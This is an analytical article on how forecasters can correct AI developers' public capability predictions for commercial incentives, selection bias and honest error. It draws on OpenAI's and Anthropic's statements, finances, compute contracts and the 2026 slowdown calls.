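# Correcting for commercial incentives when forecasting AI capability from developers' statements

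## What AI developers say about the future, and how they earn their money

Developer statements are what AI companies and their leaders say publicly about what their systems can do or will be able to do. People who forecast AI progress use these statements as evidence because the speakers can see unreleased models and research results that outsiders cannot. But the same companies also sell subscriptions, sign contracts with businesses and raise money from investors, and their customers and investors care about what AI will do next. Correcting for commercial incentives means estimating how far a statement departs from what the speaker believes because of these interests, and adjusting the forecast to match.

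Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a typical forecast on a livestream in October 2025. He said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written recap he added, "We may totally fail at this goal", a caveat that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* included but some outlets left out. A writer at The Information called the plan a "very specific prediction", and TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* took it to mean that OpenAI would release the intern to the public.

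"Plausible" could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance, and it was unclear what counted as an intern. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described a system that would significantly speed up human research. When OpenAI declared the goal met in September 2026, it instead defined the intern by its ability to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A more basic difficulty is that Altman's remark should change a forecast only if he would have been less likely to make it with no intern on the way. To judge that, a forecaster has to know what sort of statement it was and what OpenAI stood to gain from it.

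### Kinds of statement

A dated forecast is a stated belief that a named capability will arrive by a named time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That forecast fails if people were still writing more than a tenth of the code in September 2025. It is still somewhat ambiguous, because Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, and the share at Anthropic could differ greatly from the share among all the world's programmers.

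A target is a date a company says it is working towards, and the company can miss it without having held a false belief. In his recap, Altman describes the research intern as a target. If September 2026 had passed without one, that would not have shown that he had believed anything false. A target is misleading if the people who set it think they can't meet it. Outsiders can seldom establish this from a single case, but a long run of missed targets is stronger evidence.

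Preannouncement means telling the public about a product before anyone can buy it. OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 and opened it to paying users that December. A preannouncement is wrong if the product never ships, ships well after the stated date, or cannot do what the demonstration showed.

Benchmark results are scores on a fixed test, and they concern the present, though readers extrapolate from them. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, tried the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's number could still be accurate. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of the problems. If the company publishes its test conditions, a benchmark result is the easiest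 kind of statement to check, because it is wrong if someone runs the same model under the same conditions and gets a clearly different score.

Companies also make claims about their internal use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, and a workday is eight hours. The figure counts the time agents spend running, whether or not they produce anything useful. OpenAI was fairly open about this, warning that figures which are easy to collect can be hard to interpret and reporting that a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Outsiders can't show that 3.1 is wrong without OpenAI's logs, but they can accept the number and still doubt that research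 has sped up by anywhere near that much.

Finally, developers make statements about the future in legal filings, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it expects its revenue growth rate "to decline over time". Investors who buy the shares can sue if a filing misstates or omits something that would matter to a buyer.

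One document often contains several kinds of statement. OpenAI's September post includes the claim about agent-workdays, a verdict on the 2026 target and a restatement of the 2028 target, so it makes sense to classify each sentence separately.

### When a capability has arrived

A capability exists once some system can do the task, even if only inside the company that built it. It is on sale once customers can pay for it, and widely used once many of them do. Months or years can separate these stages, and developers often don't say which one they mean. OpenAI defines the intern by what a system can do in the company's own laboratory, while TechRadar's readers would have expected something they could try.

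Being on sale is also a poor guide to use. In early December 2026 OpenAI rolled out Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide, as Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, and how many of those will give Dots any work is a separate matter. Use can lag even among the people who build the tools. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent usage, made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and by mid-August was getting through more than $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. (The agents improved over those months too, so not all of the rise is people catching up.)

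The slippage ratio measures lateness by dividing the time a capability actually took to arrive by the time the speaker said it would take. If a company promises something in 12 months and it arrives in 30, the ratio is 30/12 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was on time, and a ratio below 1 means the capability arrived early. The ratio depends on what counts as arrival. If the laboratory had a working version after 18 months and customers could buy it after 30, the ratio for the same promise is either 1.5 or 2.5. Whoever compiles a track record should therefore define arrival before looking at outcomes. The record should also include overdue promises, or it will look better than it should. If a 12-month promise is still unmet after 24 months, its ratio is at least 2.

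Another common yardstick, the time horizon, measures the difficulty of the work an AI system can do. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, popularised it. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, fit a curve of success rate against human time, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. OpenAI's phrase about tasks that take a researcher "a few days" is also in human time but has no success rate, so it cannot be converted into a time horizon.

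### Where the money comes from

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives figures for both companies for the third quarter of 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10bn | $16.96bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Growth in the quarter before that | 18% | 144% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

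The last row shows operating profit as a share of revenue, after adjustments to the standard accounts. Without those adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m. The revenue figures aren't quite comparable either. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue when a cloud company resells Claude, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some sales made by partners.

The most familiar source of this money is consumer subscriptions, which are monthly fees for a better version of a chatbot. OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026, out of about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal. The subscriber figure includes business plans, which OpenAI left out when it reported 50 million in February, so the subscriber base has not necessarily doubled. OpenAI also sells advertising at a rate of about $3bn a year, or roughly 6% of revenue, according to Huxiu's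 *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

Customers with usage-billed access connect their own software to the model and pay for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. This is Anthropic's main business. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports first-half revenue of $16.28bn, of which about $13.1bn, or 80%, came from enterprise customers paying by consumption. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate above $1m a year in April. Much of this revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment and can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

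Enterprise contracts commit customers for longer. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign non-cancellable multi-year deals with a minimum spend. At the end of June it had about $10.8bn of contracted revenue still to earn, less than its revenue over the following three months. OpenAI has also been moving towards business customers, whose share of its revenue passed half in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

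AI developers use private fundraising to cover costs that their sales do not. OpenAI expects to burn $45bn of cash this year and is trying to raise $20bn, a goal it has already cut from $30bn. In November, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put the valuation for that round at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's last big private round, in May, raised $65bn at a valuation of $965bn, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

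Anthropic has since gone public, raising a record $81.3bn in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Until then, outsiders see its finances mostly through leaks, usually of an "annualised run rate", which scales revenue from a short period up to a full year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, notes that the period might be a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70bn. OpenAI later told investors that it had ended that month at roughly $50bn, and it was still there at the end of November. Multiplying third-quarter revenue of $10bn by four gives $40bn. The $50bn and $40bn figures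 can both be right, since sales were rising through the quarter, but anyone using such numbers to estimate a company's incentives should know which one they have.

### Bias, selection and honest error

In the earlier example, a company promised a capability in 12 months and delivered it in 30. Part of the 18-month delay may be commercial bias, the systematic difference between what a company says and what it believes, caused by what it gains from being believed. Part may be selection bias. Optimists are more likely to found, join or speak for AI companies, so even a completely sincere spokesperson may expect things sooner than an equally informed person elsewhere. The rest is honest error, because research is hard to predict and even a careful, disinterested forecaster would sometimes be too early and sometimes too late.

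Some invented numbers make the split concrete. Say the company's leaders privately expected the capability in 16 months, and a typical expert with no stake in the matter, shown the same evidence, would have said 24. Then

30 − 12 = (16 − 12) + (24 − 16) + (30 − 24) = 4 + 8 + 6

so commercial bias accounts for 4 months, selection bias for 8 and honest error for 6. Any of the terms can be negative. A company that publicly names a later date than it privately expects has a commercial bias too, with the opposite sign.

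Commercial bias, selection bias and honest error need different remedies. A penalty for lying should reduce commercial bias but not selection bias, because sincere optimists aren't lying. Honest error tends to average out over many independent forecasts, unless the forecasters all make the same mistake.

Outsiders normally see only the 12 and the 30. A leaked memo or a court exhibit occasionally reveals something like the 16. The 24 is the hardest to get, because experts outside the company have not seen the same evidence. When insiders expect a capability sooner than outsiders do, they may be optimistic by temperament, or they may have seen an unreleased model do something nobody else has seen.

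## The case that developers' forecasts are sales talk

Some critics think AI companies predict that AI will reach major milestones soon mainly because such predictions bring in money. Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued this in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most work at least as well as people can.

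Taylor's main point was that predictions that AI is close attract funding. Anyone who asks for a lot of money has to argue that the project is worth that much, and an AI project is worth more if AI is close. One of Taylor's examples was the Human Brain Project, which got €1.3 billion from the EU. Its founder, Henry Markram, had wrongly predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. Taylor also complained that people with short timelines often kept their reasons private because they thought open discussion might help a rival build AGI first. Taylor saw little evidence for that worry, and the secrecy kept outsiders from checking the reasons. Taylor concluded that "people are being duped into believing a lie".

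By March 2025 academics were making a similar case to the press. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, who said that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". The article also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks that developers' forecasts are sales talk, because it asked about current methods, and a respondent could still expect AGI soon from a new one. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further and call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps "tech moguls make off with billions in capital investment".

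Many people still think developers' forecasts are sales talk. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027. The newer forecast is different because it covers every digital task, but the first deadline did pass. Marcus describes Musk's errors as "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, makes the same complaint about companies' warnings of catastrophe.

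### The argument in steps

Put as an argument, the view looks like this:

1. A company gains if people believe that its technology will arrive soon.
2. Exaggerating costs the company little.
3. Listeners can't check the statement in time for it to matter.
4. So a forecaster learns little from the statement.

It is hard to dispute that companies usually gain when people believe their forecasts, but it is less clear that exaggerating does them little harm. Musk is the critics' best example, since he missed one date, named another and still got wide coverage. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet on each forecast, and Musk responded to neither offer. But Musk is unusually famous and rich, and people might not listen to a less well-known founder after a missed date.

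Defenders sometimes reply that the companies wouldn't spend such enormous sums unless they believed their own forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND, accept that the spending is some evidence, but point out that the biggest spenders are often the firms with the boldest timelines, so it doesn't independently confirm the forecasts. A firm may also spend because it would be ruined if a rival got to AGI first, even if it thinks AGI is probably far away.

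Outsiders can check developers' claims about the present, though sometimes late. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which it reported its o3 score, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the score. People also noticed that Meta had entered a specially tuned version of a model on a public leaderboard. But nobody can check a forecast for 2028 until 2028, and a forecast about AGI may be impossible to check even then, because companies can change what they mean by the term. Briefly's *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away*, a summary of a 2026 press article, says that AGI now appears routinely in investor decks and earnings calls, and that some companies have quietly lowered the standard for it.

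Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion needs something more, namely that the company would have made the same statement with no such capability on the way. The argument shows that little would stop the company from doing so, which isn't the same thing. Suppose that every company halves its real estimate. One with a strong unreleased model expects success in two years and announces one, while another expects six and announces three. Both are exaggerating, but a forecaster who knows about the halving can recover both estimates exactly. (Economists call statements that cost nothing to make "cheap talk", and have worked out when such talk can still be informative.)

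### Why an early date raises the price

An investor in an AI developer is largely paying for a small chance of an enormous outcome. Say there is a 10% chance that the company will end up worth $5 trillion, and that otherwise it will be worth nothing. The expected payoff is then $500 billion. Investors want to be paid for waiting and for taking the risk, say 30% a year, so if the payoff is T years away the company is worth

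$500bn / 1.3^T

today. With T = 6 that is about $104 billion, and with T = 3 it is about $228 billion. A company that needs $20 billion would have to give new investors about 16% of its shares in the first case and 8% in the second. So if the founders can persuade investors that the payoff is three years closer, they more than double the price without any change in the technology.

Investors don't get their money back if a developer misses its forecast date, so the forecast only has to be believable until the funding round closes. They also have little reason to complain afterwards, since they now own shares and want the next investor to believe the forecast too.

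Developers raise money repeatedly, which limits how much they can exaggerate their forecasts. Anthropic raised money at least twice in 2026. At each round, investors can ask what happened to the dates they heard at the last one. A company can exaggerate more if its missed forecasts look like near misses, or if it doesn't expect to need money again.

There is some mixed evidence on whether investors reward bold talk. Among Israeli start-ups looking for their first round of funding, van Balen, Tarakci and Sood (2018), in *Do disruptive visions pay off?*, found that one standard deviation more talk of disrupting the industry went with 22% higher odds of getting funded but 24% less money. They found the same pattern in a randomised online experiment and traced it to investors' hopes of extraordinary returns. UC Riverside's *Disruption makes startup investors balance caution against fear missing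 out* (2018) explains the smaller sums by comparing an early stake to an option, where the investor puts in a little now for the right to put in more later, when it might be less risky.

Raising the odds by 22% raises the probability by at most 22%. A bold founder's expected amount raised is therefore at most 1.22 × 0.76 = 0.93 times a quieter founder's, so bold founders raised less on average. Sood advised anyone seeking a large sum that "perhaps you should keep your disruptive plans quiet", and AI developers seek very large sums.

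It's unclear how far this applies to AI developers, because talk of disruption is different from a dated forecast and the amounts were much smaller. *Disruptive Startups Get Funding More Easily, but Less of It* (Balen, Tarakci and Sood, 2018) gives the shortfall in the second stage of funding, the series A round, as $361,000. That implies a typical round of about $1.5 million, and OpenAI is seeking more than 10,000 times that amount.

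### Recruits and governments

Developers' forecasts have audiences besides investors. Dahlgren, in *From the AI company storybook*, suggests that companies also use stories about imminent AGI to raise staff morale and to persuade regulators that slowing down would mean losing an arms race.

Recruiting works much like fundraising, because developers pay researchers partly in shares. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon makes those shares look more valuable. It also gives researchers a reason to join now, since someone who expects AGI in three years and waits two will miss most of the work. But new recruits soon see the unreleased models, and a company that had made up its evidence would struggle to keep them, so employees are probably harder to fool than investors.

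A company that says AGI is near can use that claim to ask governments for public money, help against foreign rivals or lighter rules. Taylor compared this to the "missile gap", the US Air Force's false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than the United States, which the Air Force used to justify building more. In March 2025, responding to the US government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues.

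Bold claims can also backfire with governments. The US government intervened twice in about five weeks in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same period, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a case for regulating the most advanced AI. A company that only wanted to avoid government intervention would have done better to describe its models as ordinary software.

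### Sincere optimists

Selection bias could make AI companies' forecasts too early even if nobody exaggerated. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this bias likely shifts AI experts' forecasts by decades.

Suppose that five equally large groups of people look at the same evidence about when some capability will arrive. Their forecasts are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and the right answer is 20. Only the people who say 10 find the prospect exciting enough to join an AI company. The average forecast is then 10 years inside the companies, which is 10 years too early, and 22.5 years outside them, which is 2.5 years too late, though everyone is sincere. As AI Impacts points out, most of the bias is in the smaller, self-selected group.

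AI Impacts looked for this effect in an older collection of published predictions. The median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and AI researchers expected it sooner than other people did. But people who work on AGI may also know more about it, which AI Impacts concedes could explain the gap. It therefore treats the differences between groups as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection.

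More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals on a panel that regularly makes forecasts about AI. That counts against a large bias among ordinary industry staff, but we can't infer much from it about chief executives, who have been through more rounds of selection.

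Money is one of those filters. If investors prefer founders who name early dates, the founders they fund will be optimists, even if those founders are completely honest. Taylor made a related point when critics objected to the word "scam", saying that the pressure works whether or not anyone is conscious of it. A forecaster who concludes that Altman or Amodei is sincere has therefore ruled out lying but not the influence of money.

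### What the view predicts

If developers' forecasts are sales talk, we should expect company leaders to make bolder claims when they are raising money. We should also expect bolder claims from companies that depend on outside capital than from companies with large profits from other businesses.

No published study seems to have tested either prediction. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) asserts that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles" but doesn't test the claim. Individual cases give mixed evidence on timing. Musk's April 2024 forecast came about a month before his AI company, xAI, announced a $6 billion round. The investor Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the January 2025 launch of Stargate, an AI infrastructure project he was helping to fund. But Briefly's *AGI was tech's holy grail* reports that Altman dismissed AGI as "not a super-useful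 term" in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI was still collecting a $40 billion round. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he was predicting Nobel-level AI in one to two years. Anthropic raised billions in between, and his date, if anything, moved slightly later.

AI developers raise money so often that almost any statement they make falls close to a funding round, which makes it hard to tell whether fundraising influenced the statement. Real progress adds to the difficulty, because a breakthrough makes leaders more confident and is also a good moment to raise money. To test this properly, one would collect every dated forecast a leader made and check whether the predicted date moved earlier before a funding round by more than independent forecasters' dates did over the same months.

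Four reasonably clear statements are available for comparing kinds of company. Those by Amodei and LeCun come from Sarma and colleagues, and the one by Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes from *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*.

| Speaker | Who pays for the research | Statement | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Customers and outside investors | January 2026: Nobel-level AI across several fields | 1 to 2 years |
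| Altman, OpenAI | Customers and outside investors | October 2025: "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 | About 2½ years |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Mostly Google's other businesses | June 2025: AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | About 5 years |
| LeCun, then at Meta | Mostly Meta's advertising | October 2024: human-level AI | "several years if not a decade" |

The sales-talk view predicts this order, but four statements are weak evidence. They describe different milestones, Altman's was a target, and LeCun was developing an alternative to the language models that the others were selling. The incentive could also result from the forecast, since people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to start a company that depends on it.

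Other cases fit less well. *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, Briefly's summary of a 2026 press article, says that less than two years earlier the heads of these companies had fairly similar forecasts for AGI, in the late 2020s, even though Google's finances were just as different from OpenAI's then. *Breaking Down the AI Leadership Landscape* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of a talk show, describes Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai as a true believer and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as hedged and pragmatic. In 2011, when DeepMind was a young start-up, its co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at only 50%. Dahlgren writes that no one would invest in a company that "needed two decades to develop your product", but DeepMind found investors with that public estimate of 17 years.

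### Replies to the sales-talk view

Taylor's critics argued most forcefully that a company's bias isn't evidence that its claims are false. If a company would say "AGI by 2028" whatever it believed, hearing it gives a forecaster no reason to move to an earlier or later date. Taylor agreed, and denied having argued otherwise. But people easily slip from "they would say that" to "so it isn't true", and a forecaster who does so is still letting the company's marketing shift the forecast.

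Critics also pointed out that many people with short timelines have no AI products to sell. Some work at nonprofits or universities, and in 2019 many industry researchers were saying that AGI was far off. One researcher quoted in the essay as hostile to AI's critics replied that he was more sceptical about AGI than the critic in question. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had a reason to avoid hype, and they could promise investors large profits from narrower systems without mentioning AGI. But nonprofits and universities have incentives too, since they get more attention and money if people think AI is about to become important.

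The optimists' forecasts now look more plausible than Taylor expected. The essay cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, as a sign of how widespread the distortion was. The ten years end in 2029, so the executives may still be wrong. But the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, who note that the site sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. A forecaster who followed Metaculus instead of the executives in 2020 would therefore have moved closer to the executives' forecast over the next six years.

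That shift isn't entirely independent of the companies. Outside forecasters read what Altman and Amodei say, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same mistakes. But outsiders have also watched the models improve, and anyone can test a released model for themselves.

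## The case that developers know more than outsiders

Forecasters who take developer statements seriously argue that company leaders have seen things nobody else has, and that good information can make a biased forecaster more useful than an unbiased one who lacks it.

Besides unreleased models, people inside an AI company can see early results from models still in training, and they know how much computing power the company has ordered for the next year or two. This advantage shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. A half-trained model is good evidence about the next six months, but insiders and outsiders have much the same evidence about 2035. In October 2025, Altman said he expected an AI research intern in 11 months and a full AI researcher in 29. His advantage over outsiders was probably much larger for the first prediction than for the second.

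### How 80,000 Hours weighs the leaders

In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd compares five groups of forecasters. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and steers many people towards work on AI risk, so it also benefits if people think AGI is near.) Todd says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But Todd also says that they are subject to selection bias, have an incentive to hype, lack expertise in forecasting, and have been too optimistic in the past.

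Leaders could be too optimistic and still be among the most accurate forecasters. If a capability takes three years to arrive, someone who predicted two years was too optimistic but came much closer than someone who predicted ten.

| Group | When they answered | 25% chance of AGI by | Some of Todd's reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Incentive to hype, unclear definition of AGI |
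| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Probably more interested in AI than most people |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Know less about AI, answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | Even more interested in AI |

Superforecasters are people with very good records of predicting political events, and Samotsvety is a team of them that has studied AI more closely.

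Some of the outsiders' mistakes were large. In 2022 the published researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. Todd thinks it could arguably do so in 2023 and certainly by 2024, which gives a slippage ratio between 0.2 and 0.4. The superforecasters have already been wrong about how fast the computing power used in training would grow. The leaders have missed many dates too, usually by expecting things too early.

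Todd guesses that progress will be slower than the leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years", and puts some weight on every group without saying how much. The median of the five dates in the table is 2029. Without the leaders, the median is halfway between 2029 and 2032, so counting them as one group in five makes the date about a year and a half earlier. This is only an illustration, because the groups answered in different years and used different definitions of AGI.

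The leaders' date has almost passed without AGI as most people would define it. That isn't strong evidence against them, since an event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times out of four. But Metaculus forecasters, whose estimate was close to the leaders' in January 2025, had pushed their 25% date to 2029 by February 2026.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for someone who didn't believe it. For example, a seller who knows a used car is sound can offer a warranty cheaply, but a seller who knows the gearbox is failing would have to pay to replace it. A buyer therefore learns more from a warranty than from praise for the car.

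We can sometimes work out how confident a company must be to do something costly. Suppose that a company signs a contract for $50 billion of computing power. If a much better model arrives on time, the company earns $80 billion from the extra capacity and makes a profit of $30 billion. If it doesn't, the company resells the capacity for $20 billion and loses $30 billion. When the probability of success is p, the expected profit in billions of dollars is

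30p − 30(1 − p) = 60p − 30

which is positive only if p is above 50%. So if the company signs, and is trying to make money, its leaders must think the model is more likely than not to arrive on time.

Other people's money weakens this inference. Suppose that the company has only $10 billion to lose, and would go bankrupt and leave its lenders and suppliers with the rest of the loss. The expected profit becomes 30p − 10(1 − p), which is positive if p is above 25%. If signing also impresses investors enough to be worth $5 billion to the company whatever happens, 12.5% is enough. (Selling ordinary shares doesn't have the same effect by itself. Founders who own a fifth of the company take a fifth of the gains and a fifth of the losses, so they still need 50%.)

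Anthropic took on $517 billion of compute commitments in the 11 months to August 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). That was about eight times its annualised revenue at the end of July. Leaders who expected AI to stall would be unlikely to sign such contracts. But Anthropic's revenue had also grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, and the company may have needed much of the capacity to serve existing customers. The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic expected demand to keep growing, but much weaker evidence for any particular date for powerful AI.

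Here are some other things that developers do, roughly from cheapest to most expensive for a company that doesn't believe what it is saying.

| Act | Cost to a non-believer | Why the signal may be weaker than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an interview or publishing an essay | Almost nothing until the date passes | The speaker can redefine the milestone |
| Letting outside evaluators work inside the company | They may report something embarrassing | The company can usually end the arrangement |
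| Holding back a finished model | Lost sales, and perhaps lost customers | Scarcity brings publicity |
| Postponing a stock-market listing | Less money, or money on worse terms | The company may have had other reasons to wait |
| Signing a huge compute contract | Possibly ruin | Lenders and suppliers bear part of the loss |

The order is debatable. Holding back a model for a week costs little, and a company running out of cash might find a delayed listing more dangerous than a compute contract.

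### Are warnings advertisements?

Warnings of danger are hard to place in that table. Most companies don't tell customers that their products might kill people, so an AI company that does seems to be making a sacrifice. Critics reply that a model dangerous enough to need a warning must be powerful enough to be worth buying. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the suspicion that Amodei stokes fear to protect Anthropic's market position, and sees him as "someone unusually close to the frontier" who feels obliged to describe what is coming. But Amodei could be sincere and still benefit from the warning.

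If warnings were good advertising, we would expect the big technology firms to use them too, since they also sell AI, but they have mostly played down the dangers. Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Pichai said that year that humanity could lose control of the technology.

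Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, and few people gain more from the belief that AI will be powerful. Yet in a 2023 New Yorker profile he compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. So a company can advertise AI's power without mentioning danger, and it has a good reason to leave the danger out. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because Zuckerberg feared what lawmakers would think. The US government's two interventions in the summer of 2026 suggest that this fear was reasonable.

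Comparing companies in this way has a weakness, because Microsoft and Amazon have other businesses that a scare about AI could hurt, and they don't need investors to believe in AGI. Following one person over time is more informative. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." An essay he published in September 2024 about the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. Altman's warnings became milder as he had more to sell, the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

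The events of 2026 fit the critics' view better. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes two weeks around the start of June in which both companies published warnings about the pace of AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public.

Employees' warnings are less useful as marketing. In July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI down if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Many of them probably own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable. However, signing a letter carries little personal risk, especially alongside a thousand colleagues.

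### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", saying that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that colleagues thought AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% in the next decade. Coxon left a well-paid job weeks before the company was due to list its shares, which is strong evidence that Coxon believes the warning. It is weaker evidence of when dangerous systems will arrive, and people who take jobs in AI safety tend to be worried about AI already.

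On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. The same day Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported Altman's view that "given everything happening with safety" this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Altman and Musk also supported slowing down.

OpenAI's announcement that it would delay its listing shows little about how worried Altman was if the company was likely to wait anyway. The delay looks expensive, because OpenAI was burning tens of billions of dollars a year and a listing could have valued it at $1 trillion. But Ma also notes that The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. A top consideration then was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Markets were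 still unsettled in September because of the war in Iran.

Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that OpenAI's IPO delay put pressure on Amodei to do the same. Anthropic still listed in November. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already concluded from Anthropic's preparations that Amodei was probably sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public".

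Amodei's essay carried some risk for Anthropic. Shares in AI companies fell worldwide the following Monday, not long before Anthropic planned to sell its own. But Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson quoted by Randall, doubted that investors would necessarily mind. Luria said a real slowdown would mean cancelling the listing, buying no more computing power and training no more models, and neither company was offering that.

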